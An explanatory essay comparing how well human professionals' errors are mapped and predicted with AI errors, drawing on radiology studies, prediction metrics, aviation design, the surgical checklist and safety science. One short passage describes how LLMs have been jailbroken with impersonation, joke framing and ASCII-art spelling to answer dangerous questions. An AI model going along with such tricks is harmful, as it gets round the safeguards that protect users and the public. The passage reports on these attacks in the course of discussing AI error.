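# How well the errors of human professionals are mapped and anticipated, compared with those of AI

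## What it means to predict an error

Human error is a planned action that fails to reach its goal, or a judgement that is wrong by some agreed standard, with no harm intended. Psychologists, engineers and doctors have studied it since the 1940s, first among radar operators and radiologists and later in cockpits, control rooms and operating theatres. Their work now bears on the argument that people fail in familiar ways, which organisations can guard against, while artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail where nobody expects it.

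The human half of that argument is unclear about what exactly people know, though it sounds like common knowledge. A manager may be sure that tired staff make more mistakes but have no idea how many. A hospital that knows its doctors' error rate to a decimal place may still be unable to predict which patient the next error will affect.

### Kinds of error

The basic vocabulary comes from industrial safety. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) separates errors, which are unintentional, from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. It divides errors into slips, lapses and mistakes.

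A slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of an operator who moves a switch up instead of down. A lapse is a forgotten step, as when a fitter is called away halfway through a routine job and skips the next stage when he returns. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes a tanker driver who expects to load 4,500 litres at a depot. At 3,400 litres the overfill protection stops the pump. He checked the sight glasses beforehand, so he may conclude that the probe is faulty and override it without looking further. If he does, and the compartment was already part full, he has made a mistake.

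If the depot's rules forbid an override without a second check, and the driver knows this but overrides anyway because a queue is forming behind him, he has committed a violation. According to HSE, violations are rarely malicious and usually come from a wish to get the job done.

The driver makes the same movement in both versions, and only his state of mind differs. An investigator usually has to infer this later, which is one reason HSE warns that some errors are hard to place in a single category. The categories are still useful because the remedies differ. Good training prevents mistakes but cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which happen to highly trained people on tasks they hardly need to think about. Better design can make these rarer.

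### Five levels of prediction

HSE calls human failure "normal and predictable". Predicting an error could mean predicting the kind of error, the conditions that make error more likely, the rate of errors, the person who will make them, or the particular case that will go wrong. Evidence that one of these can be predicted is not evidence that the others can. HSE bases its claim on kinds of error and on conditions, which it calls performance influencing factors (time pressure, distraction, badly designed displays and so on). It is far more cautious about rates, and its list of common pitfalls includes quoting precise failure probabilities without recording the assumptions or data behind them.

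Radiology is a good place to see the levels come apart, because the scan stays on file and somebody else can read it again.

The kinds of error in radiology are well documented. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Brady (2016) attributes 60–80% of errors to perception, where the radiologist does not see an abnormality that is visible in retrospect, and the rest to misinterpretation. He also reproduces Kim and Mansfield's classification of 1,269 errors from case conferences at a US Army medical centre. Under-reading made up 42% of them, and "satisfaction of search", in which the radiologist finds one abnormality and stops looking for others, made up 22%. Eye tracking allows a finer classification. In an experiment by Kundel and Nodine, described in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, radiologists searched chest X-rays for lung nodules.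 In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist's gaze never settled on the nodule. In 25% it settled there for less than 600 milliseconds, and in the other 45% the radiologist looked for longer and still decided wrongly.

All of these figures are shares of errors, so they would be the same whether radiologists erred once in ten scans or once in ten thousand. They also don't show whether radiologists err more on a busy Monday than on a quiet Friday.

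That requires evidence about conditions. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) compared 643 errors by neuroradiologists at one US academic hospital with the number of scans each had read on the shift. Shifts of 19 scans or fewer had 1.34 detected errors per 1,000 scans, and shifts of 67 to 90 had 3.03, about 2.3 times as many. (The paper's text gives this as "226% higher", but a ratio of 2.26 is an increase of 126%.) The study is retrospective and did not adjust for the difficulty of the scans, so it suggests a link between volume and error but does not establish one. It also does not give the true error rate because, as the paper acknowledges, its reviews caught only a fraction of the errors. If that fraction was about the same on quiet and busy days, the ratio still holds.

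A condition can also raise the error rate by too little to be of much use in predicting errors. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites major discrepancy rates of 0.13% for daytime shifts and 0.14% for overnight ones, for radiographs, ultrasound and CT. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to one extra discrepancy in 10,000 examinations. An effect found in the laboratory may also not appear at work. Experiments going back to the Second World War found that people who watch for rare targets miss more of them as time passes. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for this decline among 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme, and found that cancer detection did not fall over the course of 200 consecutive cases.

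An error rate in radiology means little without knowing which studies it covers and who decides what counts as an error. Brady cites a rate of 3–5% in day-to-day practice and about 30% in retrospective studies. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* explains much of the gap. A classic study found errors in 33% of films that contained an abnormality, whereas the figure of about 4% covers all studies in a typical practice, most of them presumably normal. The neuroradiologists' detected rate, 2.36 per 1,000, is about 17 times lower than that 4%. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* points out in its history of the human field that a discrepancy is only a disagreement between two readings. Calling one of them an error requires a reference standard, which in radiology is often the consensus of other radiologists.

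An average error rate does not identify who will make the errors either. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, which covers 106,093 screens, individual radiologists detected between 51.5% and 75.0% of cancers, and their detection rates had almost no correlation with experience (r = 0.06). In neuroradiology, by contrast, who read the scan explained almost nothing about whether it contained an error, at least in the subset of scans that Ivanovic and colleagues could check. Tests can help a little with prediction. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) matched the test-set scores of 447 British screening readers to their records in practice, and found that readers with strong records had higher average scores than those with weak ones. This difference between groups is not enough to forecast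 an individual reader's performance.

Even if we knew a radiologist's error rate exactly, we would not know which scans she will get wrong. Brady cites a study in which three experienced radiologists blindly re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans, half of which they had reported themselves. They had major disagreements with their own earlier reading in 32% of cases and with a colleague's in 26%. If a radiologist's second reading differs from her first that often, there must be some limit on how well anyone could predict either.

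A model can still learn which cases are likely to cause errors without knowing anything about the individual reader. Siviengphanom, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Model Based on Global Mammographic Radiomic Features*, took normal mammograms that 137 trainees had read and trained a model to identify, from the image alone, those that many trainees had wrongly called suspicious. It was moderately successful. Breast density, which experts mostly rely on to judge difficulty, did not separate the hard cases from the easy ones. The model predicts difficulty for trainees as a group. *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets*, which describes a similar project with qualified readers, gives a practical reason for predicting at the group level, which is that a single reader's record often contains too little data to train a model.

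### Scoring a prediction

"Moderate success" needs a measure. In an invented example, a department reads 1,000 scans and makes errors on 40 of them, a base rate of 4%. Before anyone knows which 40, a warning rule flags 200 scans as risky, and these turn out to include 30 of the errors.

| | Reading was wrong | Reading was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 790 | 800 |
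| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of actual errors that the rule flagged, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct readings that it flagged, 170 of 960, or about 18%. Precision is the share of flagged readings that were errors, 30 of 200, or 15%, compared with a base rate of 4% across all readings. A colleague who re-reads the 200 flagged scans will come across 30 errors, compared with an expected 8 in 200 scans chosen at random.

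None of these numbers means much alone. A rule that flags all 1,000 scans has a perfect hit rate, but its false-alarm rate is also 100% and its precision is 4%, the same as the base rate, so the department learns nothing about where to look. Written warnings can have the same problem. A manual that cautions that staff may see too much, see too little, act too early, act too late or forget to act covers every error, but it doesn't help anyone decide which scan to check twice. Formal error taxonomies may have this problem too, and only counting their false alarms could show that they don't.

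When professionals make fewer errors, a larger share of a warning system's flags are false alarms, even if its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. If the department made only 4 errors in 1,000 scans, the rule would catch 3 of them among roughly 180 flags, and its precision would drop below 2%.

Many rules give a score instead of a yes or no, and the user decides how high a score must be to count as a warning. A lower threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the usual measure of discrimination, which is how well the scores rank errors above correct readings in risk. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct reading, with ties counting as half. Guessing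 gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The invented rule gives only two scores, flagged and not flagged, but it still has an AUC. Pairing each error with each correct reading gives 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs. In 30 × 790 = 23,700 of them, the rule flagged only the error. In another 13,000 it flagged both or neither, and each of these counts as half. The total is 30,200, which divided by 38,400 gives an AUC of about 0.79.

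The model of Siviengphanom and colleagues scored 0.75, meaning it ranked a hard mammogram above an easy one three times in four. This somewhat overstates how well it would do in everyday work, because the study kept only the hardest and easiest quarters of its 280 cases. Earlier attempts to predict specific errors by trainees, such as missed masses, scored 0.59 to 0.61.

Calibration is a separate quality, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the scans given a 15% risk, about 15% should go wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration by sorting forecasts into bins by stated confidence, finding the gap in each bin between average confidence and the actual frequency of success, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The same calculation works for risks.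 Say the invented rule puts the risk at 60% for the 20% of scans it flags and 5% for the rest. The true figures are 15% and 1.25%, so the average gap is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.0375 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

The ranking of the scans is unchanged, so the AUC is too, but anyone who took the 60% literally would overreact badly. The opposite failure, which is easier to miss, is to give every scan the average risk of 4%. That forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all between riskier and safer scans. Much of what organisations know about their staff's errors is likewise an accurate average applied to everybody equally.

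### Explaining an error and forecasting one

All of these scores need a forecast made before the outcome was known, but most knowledge about human error comes from investigators who start with a known failure and work back to a cause. OSHwiki, the European Union's online encyclopedia of workplace safety, calls human error "an attribution after the fact".

In a study Brady cites, Harvey and colleagues went back to the earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer had since shown up on a mammogram. Reviewers who re-read the earlier images blind found evidence of cancer in 41% of cases. When they knew what had come later, they found it in 75%, so about a third of the cases became visible in the same images only with knowledge of the outcome. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the false belief that one would have foreseen what one now knows.

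Explanations of past errors also rely on a biased sample, because they leave out correct readings. Kim and Mansfield attributed 22% of the errors they studied to satisfaction of search, in which a radiologist finds one abnormality and stops looking. They did not count the scans on which a radiologist stopped after one abnormality and there was nothing more to find. Without that count, we can't tell whether a first finding is a strong or weak sign that the radiologist will miss another. An explanation can therefore fit every past error and still predict errors on new scans no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5).

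The distinction matters most when a job passes from people to machines. Much of what is known about why professionals make errors does not apply to software, which does not get tired at the end of a long shift. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. An employer can give a person the tasks on which the first system tends to fail, but would have to check all of the second system's work to catch its errors.

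A fair comparison considers human and AI errors at the same level. That people err when rushed is a fact about conditions, whereas the complaint that nobody expected an AI to fail on a particular case is about a single error. A radiologist's failure to spot a particular nodule is also unexpected.

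## The view that human mistakes are well charted and AI mistakes are not

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI systems differ from people less in how often or how badly they err than in how strange their mistakes are. Most of us can guess from experience roughly when and where a person will go wrong, and over thousands of years societies have built safeguards based on those guesses. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, go wrong in other places, so existing safeguards will miss some of their errors.

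The argument has four premises about human mistakes. People err at the edge of their knowledge, their errors cluster, they err more when tired or distracted, and those who err are often aware of their ignorance. Schneier and Sanders illustrate these premises with everyday examples and give no error counts. All four are plausible, but they need to be more precise before anyone could check them.

### What the premises would have to mean

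Most of us would make errors at the edge of our knowledge, for instance on a calculus problem. This premise predicts which person will fail at which task, but it becomes true by definition if the only sign that a topic lies at the edge of somebody's knowledge is that she got it wrong. A test would measure people's knowledge of each topic beforehand, then count their errors at work in their strong and weak topics. Even if the premise held, it would apply to mistakes but not to slips and lapses, which happen well inside a person's knowledge.

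Clustering means that one error makes another on the same topic more likely. Suppose a trainee answers 100 questions, ten on each of ten topics, and gets ten wrong. If the errors fall at random, finding one leaves any other answer with about a 9% chance of being wrong, whatever its topic. If all ten fall in one topic, finding one means that the other nine answers on that topic are wrong too. A supervisor who checks two answers per topic can expect to find two errors either way, but she can infer where the other eight are only if the errors are clustered. Real trainees fall somewhere in between, and the degree of clustering can be measured. Clustering can therefore help predict particular errors, but only after someone finds the first.

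Spot checks depend on errors clustering. According to Schneier and Sanders, an LLM's errors are spread more evenly across topics than a person's, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. If so, a model's accuracy on one kind of question is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

The premise about fatigue and distraction concerns the conditions under which people make mistakes. A testable forecast has to state in advance the condition, the direction of its effect and the size. Without the size, even the tiny overnight rise in discrepancies in children's radiology would count as confirmation, though a hospital could do almost nothing with so small an effect.

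The premise about ignorance could mean that someone who makes errors in calculus will say "I don't know" to other calculus questions or, on a stronger reading, that she doubts the very answers she gets wrong. Schneier and Sanders's example fits the weaker reading, but their contrast with AI depends on the stronger one, because they complain that an LLM sounds just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Testing the stronger reading means asking people how sure they are before anyone marks their answers, and then calculating the hit rate and false-alarm rate of their doubts.

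If the stronger reading held, it would be the most useful of the four premises, because we could use it to pick out the particular cases that need a second look. But it may hold less well at work than in a quiz. A professional who doubts her answer can look it up or ask a colleague, so many doubtful answers never become errors. The errors that remain may be mostly answers she was sure of, like the tanker driver's conclusion that his probe was faulty.

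### Human-like errors in AI

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some AI errors resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a question can drastically change an LLM's answer, and pollsters see the same effect in people. LLMs also tend to repeat what was common in their training data, for example by guessing "America" when the question is about somewhere more obscure. Schneier and Sanders compare this with the availability heuristic, the human habit of giving the first answer that comes to mind. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, as people perhaps do, and more training on retrieving facts from long texts seems to reduce the problem.

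The resemblance extends to deliberate manipulation. Some of the best ways to make an LLM break its developers' rules are tricks that con artists use on people, such as pretending to be someone else or saying the request is only a joke. Other tricks work on LLMs but would not fool a person. One group of researchers got LLMs to answer dangerous questions by spelling out words as pictures made of keyboard symbols.

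These concessions matter because Schneier and Sanders expect existing safeguards to work on AI errors that are human-like. They therefore propose research on training LLMs to make more human-like mistakes, by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. They also propose building new safeguards for the errors that remain. One such safeguard is to ask an LLM the same question many times in slightly different words, which would annoy a person. Suppose the LLM gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, independently at each attempt. The majority of three answers will then be wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%. Random errors are therefore fairly easy to reduce, even though they are hard to foresee, but repetition doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

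Schneier and Sanders also admit that people sometimes make bizarre and inconsistent mistakes, but they reply that such mistakes are rare, often point to a more serious problem, and tend to keep a person out of jobs that involve important decisions. That is sensible, but it changes the comparison, because the human errors we find familiar come partly from people whom employers have already screened. They want similar caution with AI, which they would confine to work that suits its abilities.

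### The argument from everyday reliability

An older argument, made in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from how rarely people fail badly. The US has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so if a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in ten billion ends in a death. In cosmetic surgery on healthy patients, about one patient in 300,000 dies, so if a surgeon has 200 chances per operation to make a fatal error, one in 60 million of those chances results in a death. By this estimate, drivers were about five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good deep-learning model of the time.

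The author calls these figures rough estimates, but their weakness is what they count as decisions and failures. Nobody has observed drivers making 100 decisions per mile, and at one decision per mile the same deaths would give one failure in 100 million. Several readers objected in the comments that most of a driver's errors are harmless because the next decision corrects them, so the death rate measures how often errors kill, not how often drivers make them. Others gave the engineers who design roads and vehicles some of the credit for the low death rate. One of them pointed out that surgery used to be far deadlier and became safer through better tools, procedures and training.

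One commenter answered that even if people are reliable only within a framework of knowledge and procedures, they are still the safer choice when AI systems can't use that framework. This seems right as an argument about whom to employ, but the road death rate is much weaker as evidence that human errors are predictable. It is a well-established average that insurers can use to set prices, but they can't use it to predict which driver will crash next.

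### Safeguards built around known errors

Insurers can rely on averages, and the professions can similarly guard against mistakes without foreseeing each one. Casinos rotate their dealers, in Schneier and Sanders's example, because dealers make mistakes if they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before every operation because they don't know which one would otherwise go wrong, and they count the instruments afterwards.

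The strongest version of this view is compatible with a radiologist's next error being nearly impossible to predict, since a safeguard requires knowing only the kind of error (the wrong limb) or the conditions that encourage it (a long spell at one table). On this view, we don't know even that much about AI errors, so we don't know which safeguards to use.

Some of the essay's examples require even less knowledge of what causes errors. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction in two accounts, so a wrong figure in one puts the books out of balance whatever caused it. An appellate court can overturn a judgment without knowing why the judge erred. Such checks should catch a machine's error as easily as a person's, at least when the error shows up in the result, so they are poor evidence that human errors are better mapped.

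Aviation has better evidence. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field, an Army airbase in Ohio, investigated why pilots of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s so often retracted the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. According to Roscoe's *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997), Chapanis saw at once that the wheel and flap controls were side by side and were identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport plane the controls were apart and worked differently, and C-47 copilots never made the error.

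C-47 pilots did the same task with different controls and got it right. Without that comparison, Chapanis's explanation would only have fitted the accidents after the fact. His explanation also implied a remedy that could be tested. Ground crews fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the end of the flap control on several types of plane, and pilots of the modified planes stopped retracting their wheels by mistake. Roscoe says that his history rests largely on recollection, and he gives no counts, so C-47 pilots may occasionally have made the error and the new controls may not have eliminated it. The shape-coded controls became standard worldwide after the war.

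Fitts and Jones (1947), in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, collected 270 anonymous accounts of errors in reading cockpit instruments, each from the pilot concerned or an eyewitness. The most common specific error was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, which made up 36 of the 270 (13%). The usual altimeter had three pointers on one dial, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet, and the pilot had to combine them. Instrument-reading errors were not confined to any class of pilot or level of experience, which counts against the idea that people err at the edge of their knowledge. Fitts and Jones thought that good design could eliminate most of these errors, but only after a great deal more research.

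In *Design of Instrument Dials for Ease of Reading*, Grether (1948) rejected a bigger or better-lit dial as the remedy for most of the serious altimeter errors, because the difficulty came after the pilot had seen the pointers, when he had to work out what they meant. Grether expected that a single pointer with a counter for its revolutions would eliminate most altimeter errors. In his tests of different designs, described in a paper later reprinted as *Instrument Reading* (1981), the three-pointer dial produced errors of 1,000 feet or more in over 11% of readings, compared with under 1% for a moving scale.

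That is a numerical forecast of error under particular conditions, and an air force could act on it before anybody crashed. But the 11% is the rate in the test and can't be carried over to flight. Fitts and Jones collected only errors, so their accounts provide no flight rate for comparison.

### The surgical checklist

In both aviation cases the remedy was a change to the equipment, which worked without any effort from the pilot. Many other professional safeguards are routines that people have to carry out. The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist is among the best studied, and its 19 items include several of the precautions that Schneier and Sanders mention. The team confirms aloud that the surgical site is marked, that everyone agrees on the patient and the procedure, that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and that the needle, sponge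 and instrument counts are complete. The checks take place before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in rural Tanzania. In one to four operating rooms at each hospital, trained data collectors followed patients aged 16 or over who had non-cardiac surgery, until they left hospital or 30 days had passed. The researchers compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, with no control group, and kept the study under a year to limit the effect of other changes.

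A larger test followed in Ontario, which required its hospitals to report publicly on checklist use from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used administrative health records to compare two three-month periods at each hospital, one ending three months before the checklist was introduced and the other starting three months after. The study adjusted for factors including age, type of procedure and other illnesses, but it too had no control group.

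| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% |

Both falls were statistically significant in the eight-hospital study, but neither was significant in Ontario. The checklist may still have saved lives there. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% decrease to a 3% increase, and if the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among patients in the later period. But the data rule out anything like the halving in the eight-hospital study.

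One explanation is that the checklist works but Ontario didn't really use it. After June 2010 the province's hospitals never reported compliance below 98%, but these were their own reports. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety specialist at Harvard, found such figures implausible (*Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist, 2014). Ontario also required no formal team training. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory, and the odds of death fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed.

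The other possible explanation is that the early results overstated the checklist's benefit. People may work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect), and journals are more likely to publish a hospital's improvement than its lack of one. Something besides the listed steps may also have contributed to the improvement in the eight-hospital study. At one site, staff carried out all six of the tracked safety measures for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% after, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings introduced with the checklist could explain this, as could scrutiny or chance. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but the teams knew about the study either way.

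Leading figures from both studies debated the checklist in the BMJ in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande objected that the Ontario team had looked for an effect too soon and had included mostly outpatients, who rarely die. The Ontario results partly answer both objections. Longer and shorter comparison periods gave similar results, and inpatient deaths went from 1.71% to 1.58%, a change that was also not statistically significant. Haynes and Gawande's better evidence comes from Scotland, where inpatient surgical deaths fell by 39% during a carefully supported programme, with no such change among patients who had no operation.

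David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that the large effects tend to appear in selected groups. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but there was no effect statewide. Hospitals that finish such a programme probably differ from those that drop out. The only published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths, and critics faulted it for leaving out patients whose teams had not complied. Haynes and Gawande conceded that the studies may partly identify teams that were ready to improve, but said that even those teams need tools.

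The selection argument seems to me the stronger one on deaths, though Scotland is hard to explain away.

Neither of the two large studies reported operations on the wrong limb or instruments left in patients, the errors that the checklist names most directly. Haynes and colleagues did find that teams took more of the precautions. Staff confirmed the patient and site aloud in 92.3% of operations, up from 54.4%, and completed the sponge count in 94.6%, up from 84.6%. The checklist's designers knew which steps surgical teams forget. But the same people who forget those steps have to carry out the check and not just tick the box, and in Ontario the only evidence that they did so came from the hospitals themselves.

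## The views that dispute the contrast

Two groups dispute the claim that we know how people fail. Some think Schneier and Sanders overestimate how much we know about human error and underestimate how much we could learn about AI error. Others, mostly in safety science, deny that human error can be mapped at all.

### The overstatement argument

This argument has no standard statement comparable to Schneier and Sanders's essay, and some parts of it come from people who accept the contrast. It starts from the fact that what we know about human error is mostly lists and averages, from which we can seldom predict who will fail at what.

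Human mistakes may still feel predictable because we find them easy to understand. An article from United Nations University, which largely repeats the contrast, mentions people who put salt in their coffee instead of sugar. Many of us have done something similar, but nobody could have predicted which morning it would happen. It is easy to confuse recognising a mistake afterwards with foreseeing it. A chatbot's claim that cabbages eat goats is unlike any mistake we recognise, so it feels random whether or not it is.

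Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) argue in *State of science*, a review of some 60 years of research on human error, that hindsight makes us too confident about our next forecast, so we overlook new ways that failures could happen. If they are right, we would feel that we know how people fail even if our forecasts were poor.

The other half of the argument is that AI failures have regularities too. Schneier and Sanders concede that some LLMs lose track of facts in the middle of long documents. This is knowledge of the conditions that make errors more likely, like the claim that tired people make more mistakes. A tester can also put the same question to an LLM a thousand times before it does any real work, which nobody could do with a surgeon. In principle, we could therefore map an AI system's errors in more detail than any professional's.

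Knowledge of AI errors might not stay accurate for long, though. Ray Dillinger, who commented under the essay in January 2025, warned that models trained two years apart hardly resemble each other: "They make mistakes, but they make different mistakes, in different proportions". He was cautioning anyone planning to build on the essay's account of AI errors, which may already be out of date. But his point is just as much a problem for the overstatement argument, because we may learn little about a model from thorough tests of its predecessor. People change much more slowly. Anyone reading the three-pointer altimeter of the 1940s today would presumably misread it in the same way as pilots did then.

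The argument also goes too far if it implies that lists and averages are useless, because safeguards like Chapanis's controls don't require anyone to predict who will err next.

### "Human error" as a verdict

In *What's wrong in my thinking about Errors?*, Om (2026) describes meeting the objection from safety science after he argued in an earlier post that we accept human errors but are harsher on machines. Courtney Nash of the Resilience in Software Foundation and John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, told him that this premise was wrong. As Om understood Nash, we don't forgive human errors at all; we use the phrase "human error" to close an investigation, and the operator takes the blame for faults in the system around her. Om is revising his thinking but says his original premise still feels real to him.

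For example, a reader who had investigated mining incidents wrote in the comments that his team would never have accepted "the worker put an arm in the machine" as a finding, and that a missing guard wouldn't have been enough either. They would have asked whether somebody had removed the guard because it made the job too hard, or whether the company had required guards without paying to fit them.

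These ideas go back at least to 1983, when the psychologist David Woods, according to Read and colleagues, called on researchers to look "behind human error" at the designs that induce it. Erik Hollnagel questioned in the same year whether human error existed as a phenomenon. Woods, Sidney Dekker and others later developed the argument in the book *Behind Human Error*. Hollnagel and Amalberti (2001) advised people to stop using the term "human error" and to study variability in performance instead.

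On this view, "error" is a judgement people make after learning the outcome. The investigator compares what the operator did with what would have prevented the accident, something she knows only because the accident happened. Read and colleagues also cite research showing that people assign more blame when the consequences are worse.

The word "error" is also ambiguous. If a nurse gives ten times the right dose, "error" can mean the miscalculation, the act of giving the overdose, or the harm to the patient. A hospital that counts harm will get a different total from one that counts miscalculations.

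The best-known statistics on human error depend partly on where investigators stop looking for causes. Read and colleagues report that writers on safety commonly blame human failure for 50–90% of accidents, depending on the industry, and that the US road safety agency attributes 94% of crashes to the driver. If investigators also examined the layout of the junction, the driver's share could fall without any change in the crashes.

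Dekker (2006) attacks error counting with a deliberately absurd calculation in which doctors are 7,500 times less safe than gun owners because they cause many more accidental deaths. The example is weaker than it looks because it ignores how often each has the chance to kill someone. Doctors spend their days treating sick people, while most guns go unused on a given day. That is a reason to count better, but Dekker's deeper point, that somebody has to decide what counts as an error, still holds.

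### Work as imagined and work as done

Hollnagel's alternative is a theory of why work usually succeeds. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) use "Safety-I" for the approach that defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong. People who follow this approach look for the cause of each failure and remove it or put up a barrier. Hollnagel and his colleagues say the approach assumes that every part of a system, including the people, either works or malfunctions. They accept this for equipment but not for people, whose work constantly varies and needs to vary.

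Clinical work has to vary because nobody can write complete instructions for it. A clinical guideline on a common complaint such as headache or asthma may run to 50 pages or more. An emergency doctor who read and applied all of it for every such patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some public health systems technically have over 2,000 policies in force.

Staff adapt their work to the time, information and equipment they have, so what they actually do (work-as-done) can differ from the job as rules and managers describe it (work-as-imagined). The Flight Safety Foundation associates work-as-imagined with designers and managers, and work-as-done with pilots and maintenance technicians.

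Hollnagel and colleagues argue that these adjustments are why work goes right and also why it sometimes goes wrong. The adjustments are approximate, because time and information are short, but they are nearly always good enough. Occasionally several ordinary variations coincide, such as a nurse's headache and a quarrel between two departments over resources, and a patient comes to harm though nothing has malfunctioned. The approach called "Safety-II" starts from the successes. If a task fails once in 10,000 times, an investigator who studies only the failure ignores 9,999 cases in which people did much the same thing and it worked. On this view, a catalogue of errors would be a list of normal behaviour that happened to end badly, and it could not be used to predict which normal behaviour will end badly next.

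The same adjustment can lead to both success and failure and still be a useful warning sign. In an invented example, the nurses on a ward give 1,000 doses of a drug and skip the second check on 300 of them because the ward is busy. Ten doses are wrong, including six of the unchecked ones. An investigator who looks only at the errors will find a skipped check in 60% of them and call it a cause. A proponent of Safety-II will reply that 294 of the 300 unchecked doses were fine. Both are right, but an unchecked dose was 3.5 times as likely to be wrong as a checked one (2% against 0.57%). Calculating that ratio requires data on the correct doses too, which error catalogues usually omit.

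Safety-II also matters for any plan to replace people with AI, because error records list what people got wrong but omit the failures they prevented by adjusting how they worked. An employer who compares a nurse's recorded errors with a machine's may therefore undervalue the nurse. Hollnagel and colleagues quote Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 remark that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate".

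### One accident analysed both ways

The wartime accidents that Chapanis investigated show where the two approaches differ. Suppose a B-17 pilot has landed safely and means to raise the flaps, but raises the wheels instead. Read and colleagues add that crews used the identical flap and wheel switches in sequence, and that the mistake came during landing, when the workload was high.

A Safety-I analysis works back from the damaged plane. The pilot intended the right action but moved the wrong switch, which is a slip. The switches made the slip easy, and the workload made it more likely. The remedy is to make the switches feel different and then check that the number of such accidents falls. A careless investigator might stop at the slip and recommend more training for the pilot.

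A Safety-II analysis starts from all the landings on which the pilot raised the flaps correctly. The pilot is supposed to identify the correct switch before touching it (work-as-imagined), but in practice he presumably often found it by position and habit while watching the runway (work-as-done). That habit worked on nearly every landing but failed on this one. An order to look down at the switches every time might have prevented some of these accidents and caused others. The better remedy is to make the habit safe, as the rubber wheel and the wedge did.

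Both analyses lead to the same knobs, so the case can't settle the dispute. It does show the effect of hindsight, since two identical switches look like an obvious hazard once we know how the landing ended. But according to Read and colleagues, the people who made such errors were often as puzzled by them as the psychologists were.

Neither analysis, as usually done, would record an error by whoever specified the identical switches. Read and colleagues say that our knowledge of human error is still largely limited to front-line workers. Investigators can compare a pilot's actions with a written procedure, but a designer's or manager's decision looks like a reasonable trade-off and may have been made years before the accident. This is a large gap in the map of human error, and Schneier and Sanders's examples, such as casino dealers and surgeons, do not reveal it.

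### The case for counting errors

Some specialists still defend the word "error" and the tools built on it. They argue that people can't learn from errors without talking about them, and that distinguishing honest slips from deliberate violations can protect staff from unfair blame. Read and colleagues want to move beyond "human error" and reject it as a cause of accidents, but they credit error taxonomies with helping investigators learn from near misses and helping designers build systems that tolerate mistakes. They also recommend that designers keep using some error-prediction methods, as long as they keep the wider system in mind.

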